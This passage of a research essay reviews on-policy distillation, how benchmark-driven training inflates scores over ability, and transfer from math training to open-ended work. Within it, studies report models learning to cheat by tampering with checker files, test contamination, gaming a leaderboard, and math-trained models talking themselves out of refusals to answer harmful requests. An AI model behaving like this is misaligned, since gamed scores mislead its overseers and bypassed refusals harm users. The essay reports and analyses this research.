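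Thinking Machines then ran a similar experiment, in which SFT on 400,000 prompts brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts, raised this to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much computing, depending on whether the computing used to generate the teacher's text is counted. However, the SFT figure is extrapolated from a trend. The calculation also assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the actual teacher was an 8-billion-parameter model that worked slightly better.

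The student seems to learn a general way of working more than the solutions to particular problems. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, and the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) found that a teacher with extra reinforcement learning helped students even on training problems it could not solve, while a teacher trained by the same recipe as the student did not help even on problems it always solved. Facts are harder to pass on this way. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in experiments with invented skills and facts, students carried out the skills correctly in over 95% of attempts but were correct at most about 30% of the time when the answers depended on new facts.

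### When the student does not learn

Training a student on its own attempts helps only if the teacher's grades on those attempts are useful. Thinking Machines calls the loss "unhackable" because a low value always means the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's behaviour. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a low loss did not prevent the student from getting worse. The student and teacher used different markers to end an answer. The teacher gave the student's marker a very low probability, so training suppressed it. But the student almost never wrote the teacher's marker, so it never received a good grade for doing so and didn't learn to use it. Its answers grew longer and began to repeat themselves. The teacher tended to repeat itself too when continuing these texts, so the two models still agreed closely while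 the answers got worse.

This failure violates the uTε bound's requirement that the expert be able to recover from the student's mistakes. Using the same marker for both models, or leaving it out of training, fixed the problem. More generally, Zhang and colleagues show that a sampled token's probability changes little when already close to 0 or 1. Starting with a round of SFT helps because it makes the teacher's preferred tokens likely enough for the student to sample them. Zhang and colleagues also switched to forward KL wherever the student assigned too little probability to those tokens, which raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 points in programming.

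### Agreement on wrong answers

Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, measured how often a teacher's token probabilities are close to a student's in attempts that end in a wrong answer. The student, Qwen3-8B, made 1,024 attempts at mathematics problems, and the teacher was Qwen3-32B. Of all the tokens the student generated, 68% came from wrong attempts and had about the same probability under both models.

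That figure mostly reflects how often the student failed. The student got only 36% of its attempts right, and its wrong attempts were longer, so they contained 74% of all tokens. They also contained 73% of the tokens on which the models agreed, so agreement barely predicts whether an attempt will succeed. After an early mistake, the later steps can follow sensibly from it, so the two models can still agree on them. Even on problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts, agreement on failed attempts made up 15% of the tokens.

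Disagreement between student and teacher is a weak indicator of whether an attempt is correct. *DiffGate* (2026) found almost the same amount of disagreement on correct and incorrect mathematics attempts, and only slightly more on incorrect programs than on correct ones. According to *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), 20% of token positions account for 94% of the loss, so training depends mostly on a small number of disagreements. Some of these disagreements are only about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4".

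Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, tested whether the teacher's grades push the student towards success. At points where an attempt could continue in several ways, they had the student finish the attempt many times from each possible next token. From the results, they worked out which change in the next-token probabilities would most increase the student's chance of success. They then measured how closely the direction of the change the teacher's grades would cause matched the direction of this best change, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). On yes-or-no reading questions, the average was about 0.03. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, it was 0.001 on correct attempts and 0.058 on incorrect ones. A weak push towards success can still add up over many thousands of tokens, but it seems to come almost entirely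 from failed attempts.

If so, leaving out failed attempts should lower scores a lot. Ma tried this and got an average score of 75.2%, compared with 76.2% for ordinary on-policy distillation. Each method had only two training runs, so the difference could be noise. The two studies also used different students and tasks, so it is still unclear how much failed attempts matter.

Two proposed remedies use a checker as well as a teacher. *DiffGate* applies the teacher's grades only to attempts that the checker rejects. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) adds up the teacher's grades over a whole attempt and drops the attempt if the total conflicts with the checker's result. Such conflicts occurred in a substantial fraction of cases throughout training. Neither remedy can be used directly for a memo to the finance director, because no program can check whether the memo is right.

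### Several specialist teachers

A developer can also use a different teacher for each kind of task, as in MOPD, where specialist copies of one model teach another copy. This lets the developer improve the skills separately before combining them.

Starting all the models from the same copy probably also makes the teaching work better. Zhang and colleagues gave one student two teachers. The student already gave high probability to the tokens that one teacher preferred, and it improved substantially with that teacher but little with the other. A version of the student with extra reinforcement learning is usually a teacher of the first kind. Thinking Machines found that a base model taught by its own reinforcement-trained version could catch up with it in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than the reinforcement learning had taken. But somebody still has to create each specialist, which is hardest for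 work that no program can check. Adding more teachers also doesn't cover kinds of task that have no specialist.

### Little evidence from realistic work

These studies of on-policy distillation mostly test mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. Ma's results suggest that the gains may not carry over well even to other mathematics problems. All six trained models improved by 3.6 to 5.3 points on new problems from the same collection as the training problems, but their changes on MATH-500 ranged from −1.0 to +0.2 points. Thinking Machines' company assistant is closer to real use, and its score on questions about internal documents rose from 36% to 41% during on-policy distillation, but these are short questions with known answers. MOPD's software specialist works on longer tasks, but a program can still check them.

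The studies of long runs use more realistic tasks, but they test a mixture of released models and don't compare students with their own teachers. Neither group of studies has measured whether a student falls further behind its teacher as tasks get longer, or whether on-policy distillation prevents this. Researchers could train one student on a teacher's traces and another on its own graded attempts, choose versions that score the same on short tasks, and then test both on longer ones. If compounding mistakes cause the gap, the student trained on its own attempts should outperform the other by more as the tasks get longer.

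Students of closed models may be the most prone to compounding mistakes. The students' developers often can't get the teacher's probabilities, which they would need to grade the student token by token, so they train the student mainly in states that the teacher reached.

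## How training towards a checker separates score from ability

Developers also decide which training data, settings and checkpoints to keep, and they often decide by benchmark score. (A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.) We can write the score as

S = A + B,

where A is general ability that would also help with other work, and B is whatever helps on this test alone, such as leaked answers, practice with the question format, errors in the checker or plain luck. The developer sees only S. Keeping the checkpoint with the highest S therefore favours a high B as well as a high A, and so does choosing data or a training recipe by S. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect if its reward works like the benchmark's checker, because it reinforces any way of passing.

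Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer has 30 checkpoints. A and B vary independently among them, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. S then has a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the best of the 30 should score about 4 points above average. If a checkpoint scores d points above average, its expected advantage in ability is

d × var(A) / (var(A) + var(B)).

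The two variances are equal, so a checkpoint chosen for scoring 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better in ability. If the average checkpoint trailed its teacher by 4 points, the chosen one would match the teacher's score but still be about 2 points behind in ability. Ability accounts for even less of the lead in score if the checkpoints are more alike in ability. If the standard deviation of A were halved and that of B stayed the same, only a fifth of any lead would reflect ability.

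*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "winner's curse" for the difference between a chosen candidate's score and its performance on fresh data. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a competition with public and private leaderboards. Of the submissions compared, the one with the best public score (0.856) had one of the worst private scores (0.832). The one with the best private score (0.860) ranked only near the middle on the public leaderboard.

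A competition for AI agents had a similar result. According to *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), every entry with the top public planning score of 72.7 lost at least 9 points on the hidden test, while one entry rose from 45.5 to 63.6. These scores are all multiples of one eleventh, so the test probably had 11 tasks. The rise would then be only two tasks, and luck can change scores a lot on a test that small.

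### Leaked questions

The most direct way to raise B is contamination, where test questions or answers get into the training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured its effect by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on two sets of roughly 14,000 to 15,000 examples. One set was clean, and the other included three copies of six whole benchmarks. The leaked questions raised the average score on those benchmarks from 42.5 to 53.3, and the AIME 2025 score from 21.7 to 40.0. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.2, so contamination produced over half of that gain with about 1% of the data.

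*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have had only pretraining, for benchmark leaks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 80% of GSM8K word for word.

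Marking every reproduced question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place among the four models to last. The average for DeepSeek's base model fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The adjustment is harsh because ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, but it also misses any leak that the model paraphrases or doesn't write out.

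Contamination can make RLVR look more effective than it is. Some studies found that even random rewards improved Qwen2.5's mathematics scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points out that such gains rarely appeared in other models, such as Llama, and argues that Qwen2.5 may have seen the test problems during pretraining.

A teacher trained on test questions can raise a student's score on that test even when the developer keeps those questions out of the student's training data. *Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2024) trained a tiny language model on the answers to GPQA-Diamond, then had it teach another model of the same size using only medical exam questions. The student scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, while the same kind of model without the contaminated teacher scored 26%, about chance. The effect was much weaker in more modern students, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model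 reached only 39%. The students also learned from the teacher's probabilities, which developers can't usually get from a closed model.

### Tuning on a public test

Even if no test questions leak, a developer can repeatedly use the test to choose training settings. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures how much this inflates scores, using 36,000 trained image and text classifiers. Each run tried 30 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. The paper compares the combination that did best on the test with the one that did best on separate validation data.

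Choosing settings by their test scores raised scores on all five benchmarks, but usually by less than the variation between repeated runs. On CIFAR-10 it made no difference in 48% of runs, almost always because both methods picked the same settings. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

Thirty tries at a handful of settings is a mild test, though. A language-model developer can also choose among data mixtures, prompts and answer formats, and can keep doing so for months. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) simulated an attacker who repeatedly submits models to a leaderboard to climb it. When the leaderboard gave detailed feedback, a tenth of the attacks on one collection of language-model results opened a gap of about 12 points or more between the reused questions and held-out ones. With more limited feedback, the figure was 3.5 points. These were deliberate attacks,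 so they show what is possible, not what developers normally do.

### Practising on copies of the test

Developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble the test. In reinforcement learning for agents, an environment consists of tasks, tools for attempting them, and a checker that gives the reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that Chinese companies can keep up on any test in the Artificial Analysis index if someone can turn the test into an environment or build one that mirrors it. Lambert says the leading US companies pay very high prices for new environments, and the companies following them buy the same ones later at a steep discount. These claims are informed opinion, and Lambert gives no measurements to support them.

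MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and slightly changes the requirements or the starting code, for instance by asking for lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the modified ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. We would expect drops like these from models that had practised on very similar tasks. But the modified tasks may simply be harder, and the comparison did not include a model known never to have practised.

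The same researchers tested the Kimi models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line. By another language model's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When the researchers separately asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Harmony textbooks give similar ranges, so this could be a good guess, but guessing is a weaker explanation for the increase from K3 to K3.1 Pro. One of the environments in K3.1 Pro's extra reinforcement learning could have contained the tests or a close copy of them.

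### Fooling the checker

A model can also pass by exploiting a mistake in the checker. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) set arithmetic puzzles that a model could pass by solving them or by tampering with the files that define and check them. A second check, not used in training, recorded whether the model had really solved the puzzle.

They first trained students on about 15,600 traces from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every trace that passed the ordinary check. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. The students almost never cheated at first, but many learned to during RLVR. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen student eventually cheated on 96% of the puzzles. As cheating became more common, real success stalled in some models and fell in others, so S rose while A stayed flat or fell.

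Of eight models trained with RLVR without the teacher's traces, only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. So the few bad traces made cheating much more common, although some models resisted, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama student that hardly cheated even after training on them. Filtering traces by their results, as VibeThinker-3B's developers did, can't remove a trace that fooled the checker.

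### What passing the tests leaves out

A program can pass every test and still be something nobody wants to maintain. In METR's small 2025 review, METR's own staff judged the 15 submissions and found none fit to merge. METR (2026) followed with a larger study in which four active maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, by five AI models. The patches covered 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and most had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch.

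The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the models' automated test scores and their acceptance rates from 35 points to 24. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem.

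METR also estimated how long a task each model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Model | Automated tests | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4 on the tests but lower in the maintainers' judgement. METR warns that these estimates are rough, so the reversal may be noise, but METR also found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in code quality.

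We can't conclude that training towards tests caused the gap between the test scores and the maintainers' verdicts. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. If training were steadily raising test scores more than quality, the gap should grow over time. METR estimates that it grew by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence is weak, and the estimate falls to 4.1 points a year among models that were the best available at release.

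OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. The most common flaw was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless it happens to use that name.

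The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them fairly, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most about 84%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in CAISI's test. That score doesn't prove that Opus 4.8 had seen the answers, because some of the flawed tasks are very hard rather than impossible, and a model can sometimes guess what the tests require. But near the top of the scale, extra points depend more and more on B.

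OpenAI found signs that models had been trained on some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each reproduced details of some original fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, its reasoning mentioned the later software release that introduced a parameter the tests required.

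OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. By then the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the 30% estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes.

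### Copying the teacher's mistakes

In distillation, the teacher acts as an imperfect checker, because training rewards the student for agreeing with it. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student can get better at imitating its teacher while getting worse at the task, which they call teacher hacking in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. Suppose 1% of good summaries contain an invented detail, compared with 6% of the teacher's summaries and 3% of the student's before distillation. If distillation raises the student's rate to 5%, the student has moved closer to the teacher and further from good summaries.

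Nobody has a complete description of good summaries, so Tiapkin and colleagues used a third model, an "oracle" with 3 billion parameters, to define the correct distribution of answers. They trained the teacher and the student briefly on the oracle's answers, then trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities on several hundred thousand prompts. They measured how far the student's probabilities were from the teacher's and from the oracle's on new prompts.

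As the student trained for up to 50 passes on a fixed set of teacher answers, it kept getting closer to the teacher. It also got closer to the oracle at first, but then moved away. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would get worse at matching the teacher on new prompts. A developer who measured only agreement with the teacher would see steady improvement.

Teacher hacking did not appear when the teacher or the student wrote fresh answers for every pass, or when training stopped after one to three passes. Spreading a fixed number of teacher answers over many prompts worked better than collecting several answers for each of a few prompts. When the set of prompts was fixed, two or three answers per prompt worked better than one.

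The models were old and small, with at most 800 million parameters in the teacher, and the experiments measured distances between distributions, not answer quality. Fresh answers do not give complete protection either. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that occasionally wrote faulty responses that the teacher scored highly, so on-policy distillation made them more common until the student's output collapsed. Excluding the faulty responses from training let the student recover, and starting from a student with cleaner output avoided the collapse.

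### Does tuning to a test also build ability?

Choosing or training a model by a checker's score often improves its ability too. The chosen checkpoint in the opening example really is 2 points better than average, and six of Khalifa and colleagues' models learned to solve puzzles from a checker they could have cheated. Lambert thinks the leading Chinese companies focus slightly more on benchmarks than US ones do, but he calls it naive to attribute the Chinese companies' results to overfitting.

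Scores on public questions also tend to rank models correctly. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared results on the original questions from four benchmarks with results on paraphrased versions. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions scored about 19 points higher on the original wording, after a correction for differences in difficulty. But the rankings of 47 ordinary public models on the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Similarly, in image recognition, Fregonara and colleagues cite studies in which new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lowered accuracy by 3 to 15 points but kept the models in the same order.

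This is good evidence that public scores have some value, but weaker evidence about whether a student has caught up with its teacher. The 47 models are fairly old and differ widely in ability, so their order is easy to preserve, whereas a student and its teacher may be only a few points apart. The order also depends on the models being similarly contaminated. One deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on GSM8K when Xiao and Cheng switched to paraphrases, and removing leaked questions put ERNIE behind three models it had beaten. A difference in contamination might explain open models' longer lag on private benchmarks. Paraphrasing also leaves the type of problem unchanged, so a student that had learned only how to do school mathematics tests would pass both versions.

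To find out whether tuning built ability, researchers could test one student before and after tuning on the public test, on unseen questions of the same kind, and on different work that needs the same skill, judged by people who don't know which version produced it. A second copy of the student, trained for equally long on unrelated data, would show how much of any gain came from extra training in general. If the tuning built ability, all three results should improve. A gain on the public test alone would point to leaked questions or luck, and a gain on both sets of questions but not on the other work would mean that the student had learned the type of test. The comparison needs many questions. In the opening example, it has to distinguish a 4-point gain from a 2-point one, and for a model that gets about 80% right, a single score has a standard error of 1 point with about 1,600 questions.

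## Transfer from mathematics, code and puzzles to open-ended tasks

A student that has really learned to solve mathematics problems may still improve little on other work. Solving hard problems builds habits that help with almost any task, such as splitting it into parts, checking each result, backtracking when an approach fails, and persisting. In the invoice week, these habits would help the student trace a mismatched payment to the wrong discount. But the student won't learn from mathematics which policy applied in March or how much detail the finance director wants.

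Suppose a model has to write a page for a director. The page will be good only if the model reasons well, has the right facts and correctly judges what the director wants. If these three conditions are independent, the chance of a good page is the product of their probabilities.

| | Reasoning | Facts | Judgement | Good page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 60% | 90% | 50% | 27% |
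| Student after mathematics training | 90% | 90% | 50% | 41% |
| Teacher | 90% | 95% | 80% | 68% |

If a mathematics test depends only on reasoning, the recovery ratio is 1 on that test and 0.33 on the page, even though everything the student learned carried over. In practice, some of what the student learned may not carry over.

### Learning mathematics from solutions or from rewards

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 open models with strong mathematics scores on other kinds of task. Their transferability index is

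TI = 100 × Δ(other tasks) / Δ(mathematics),

where Δ is the average, over a group of benchmarks, of the gain in score divided by the starting score. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than models trained with SFT, whose indices were often negative on tasks that need little reasoning.

Released models differ in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics examples. They trained one copy on correct solutions generated by Qwen3-32B and another with RLVR, using only the final answers.

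| Benchmark | Task | Before | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting made-up claims | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
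| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The two copies score similarly in mathematics, science and planning, but the SFT copy lost 27 points on IFEval while the RLVR copy held steady. On the four tasks that need little reasoning, the index is −41 for the SFT copy and +29 for the RLVR copy.

The index exaggerates gains from a low starting score. CoQA alone accounts for nearly 90% of the RLVR copy's gain on those four tasks, because the untrained model scored only 10.0. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so a score of 2.3 is far below chance. The SFT copy probably often failed to answer in the format the grader expected, which is a real fault but not a loss of ability.

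SFT also changed the model more. Huan and colleagues measured the KL divergence between its token probabilities before and after training. For a copy trained on Qwen3-32B's answers without long reasoning, it was 0.372 on MATH-500 and 0.283 on IFEval, compared with 0.084 and 0.019 for the RLVR copy. When they asked for a resignation email, SFT had changed the ranking of 158 of the tokens in the reply, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively". RLVR had changed 14. (The SFT reply may simply have been longer.)

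These results agree with the finding in *RL's Razor* that models forget more when fine-tuning changes their outputs more. Huan and colleagues' measure of change in internal activations fits this pattern less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift was 38.2 for the SFT copy in the table and 36.9 for the RLVR copy, although their scores on those tasks differed greatly.

### When SFT transfers too

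The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) credits Chu and colleagues (2025) with the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". They found that SFT steadily lowered performance on unfamiliar versions of a card game and a navigation task. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this kind of failure to training with one fixed wording of the instructions. When training included varied instructions and written reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on a card game and a box-pushing puzzle.

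*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same base model and teacher as Huan and colleagues, with about 20,000 mathematics examples. One pass through the data gave the same weak transfer. When training continued to eight passes, scores on many other tasks fell at first and then rose above their starting level.

Ren and colleagues also trained a copy on only the final write-ups of the same solutions, without the reasoning. They trained another on traces of Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

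| Benchmark | Before | Mathematics traces | Write-ups only | Countdown traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 43.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 53.0 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 61.3 |
| Quality of chat replies | 0.53 | 1.42 | 2.11 | 1.36 |

Countdown requires only basic arithmetic, so its traces could hardly have taught the student competition mathematics. The 27-point gain on AIME more likely came from habits such as trying options, checking them and backtracking. But training on the write-ups alone gave the best results on IFEval and on chat replies scored by another model. Long reasoning helped much more with hard problems than with ordinary requests.

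Transfer also depended on the student. Training on Countdown traces raised the AIME score of InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker reasoner despite its size, only from 1.7 to 2.3. A 1.7B Qwen3 student gained little or got worse on every benchmark after training on the mathematics traces. The data mattered too. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered the 14B student's LiveCodeBench score from 37.5 to 20.4.

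Persistence can carry over to tasks where it is unwanted. After training on mathematics traces, all three models that Ren and colleagues tested complied with harmful requests more often. The share of responses in which the models reasoned their way into complying, with phrases such as "for educational purposes", rose from 6% before training to 67% afterwards. Ren and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to treat their own refusal as another obstacle to work around.

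Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the usual comparison of reinforcement learning with SFT gives SFT less data. Their reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while SFT typically gets one correct solution. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average on 12 non-mathematical benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one solution per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse on the other tasks. SFT caught up on those tasks when it was trained on as many attempts as reinforcement learning used, about 138,000, even though about 98,000 of them ended in a wrong answer.

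The best SFT mixture outperformed reinforcement learning, but 90% of its data came from the model trained with reinforcement learning, so the result is closer to distilling that model than to replacing reinforcement learning. Answer format may again explain part of the difference. After training on one solution per problem from Qwen3-14B, the student scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test, well below the roughly 10% expected from guessing.

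So the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning doesn't by itself determine whether mathematics training will transfer. Transfer seems to be among the worst when a student is trained for one pass on a stronger model's solutions, a common way to distil that takes little compute.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Developers commonly train models on open-ended requests with a reward model trained on people's preferences to score whole answers. This differs from mathematics RLVR in both the prompts and the reward, so we can't tell which difference matters by comparing the two. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately in *Where and What to Reward?*.

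Each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts, which were competition mathematics problems, web questions with known answers on many subjects, or chat requests. The reward came either from a checker, which compared the final answer with the known one, or from a reward model that was not given the known answer. The last two columns show how often a language model preferred the copy's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model.

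| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
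| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

One copy of a pretrained model was trained on mathematics with a checker, and another copy of the same model was trained on chat with a reward model. They scored nearly the same on MATH-500 and HumanEval, but on AlpacaEval the first scored 29.9 and the second 61.2. A model can therefore match another on verifiable benchmarks and trail far behind it on open-ended requests purely because the two were trained with different prompts and rewards.

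Training on mathematics with a checker improved chat answers a lot at first. Some of this improvement probably came from learning to finish answers, since the untrained model hit the length limit on 26% of Arena-Hard answers and the trained copy on only 3%. The gains then levelled off. The AlpacaEval score was 27.2 after five passes through the prompts, 29.7 after ten and 29.9 after fifteen, while chat training with a reward model scored 42.4, 45.1 and 61.2. More checkable data doesn't seem to help, since General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a checker on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3.

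A checker gives the same reward to a clear solution and a confusing one if both end in the right number. Replacing it with a reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when training used mathematics prompts, but 12.7 when it used web prompts. Competition problems probably leave little room for one correct answer to be better than another, so a model can't learn much about quality from them, even with a reward model.

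Yin and colleagues suggest that chat training may help with mathematics because a good reward model partly rewards correct reasoning. The base model also seems to have had most of the necessary ability already, since 1,000 chat prompts were enough to raise its MATH-500 score to 76.4. The chat prompts also included some mathematics and code, with about 4% concerning mathematics and 24% technology and computing. On AIME, the hardest of these tests, training on mathematics with a checker still gave slightly better results than chat training.

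Yin and colleagues could not combine chat prompts with their checker, because chat requests have no single right answer. To score open-ended answers with programs, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had GPT-4o-mini pick out keywords from good reference answers and write small programs to check features such as length and formatting. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these checks raised its average on five open-ended benchmarks from 11.6 to 39.8, compared with 37.3 when training with a reward model. Most of the advantage over the reward model was in following explicit instructions, and on AlpacaEval it was less than a point. So a program can reward better chat answers, but here the checks depended on reference answers that GPT-4o-mini had also written, so the method is partly distillation.

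The order of training also matters. When Yin and colleagues applied mathematics RLVR after chat training, the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. A developer who finishes with benchmark-like training could lose open-ended quality without any sign of it in the mathematics scores.

The experiment tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on single replies, without extended reasoning or tools. Language models judged the open-ended answers, and the judge may favor some of the same qualities as the reward model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge, chat training's lead over mathematics RLVR on AlpacaEval shrank from 31 points to 13, which is still far more than noise. Choosing between two replies is also very different from judging a week of office work.

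### Training on puzzles and games

Puzzles are a good test of whether reasoning habits carry over, because they share little content with other tasks. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics. SFT on a DeepSeek model's puzzle traces raised its AIME 2025 score from 9.4 to 27.0, and reinforcement learning on puzzles then raised it to 29.6. Most of the gain came from imitating a teacher on an unrelated task. The model had learned mathematics earlier, so training on puzzles only had to improve how it used that knowledge.

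Before the puzzle training, the model's solutions to very hard olympiad problems contained almost no tentative hypotheses or backtracking. Afterwards, they averaged 2.0 hypotheses and 0.4 backtracks. Reinforcement learning then cut hypotheses by about 70% and backtracks by about 80%, while making chains of calculation and checking longer. On the puzzles, the model increasingly found the right approach on the first try and had less reason to switch to another.

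Maniparambil and colleagues added a bonus for correct but unusual solutions, which restored much of the lost behaviour. Given 32 tries at each olympiad problem, the model solved 16% of them at the start, 23% after SFT, 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 36% with the bonus. But single-try accuracy rose only from 1.5% to 3.2%. On the problems that only the bonus version solved, 3 of its 24 successful attempts contained the recovery patterns the researchers were looking for, so restored backtracking can't directly explain most of the improvement.

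*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compared games with mathematics and code as training material. Reinforcement learning on 100 text-based games raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning problems, from 56.0% to 63.5%. The same method reached 62.3% with mathematics and 59.0% with code. Games led mathematics by only 1.2 points, and Reasoning Gym itself includes games. Changes on recent mathematics competitions and on software repair were inconclusive.

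Other experiments also found gains in mathematics:

- *SPIRAL* (2025) had models play games against themselves and reports improvements of up to 10.5% on reasoning benchmarks, more than from SFT on 25,000 expert games.
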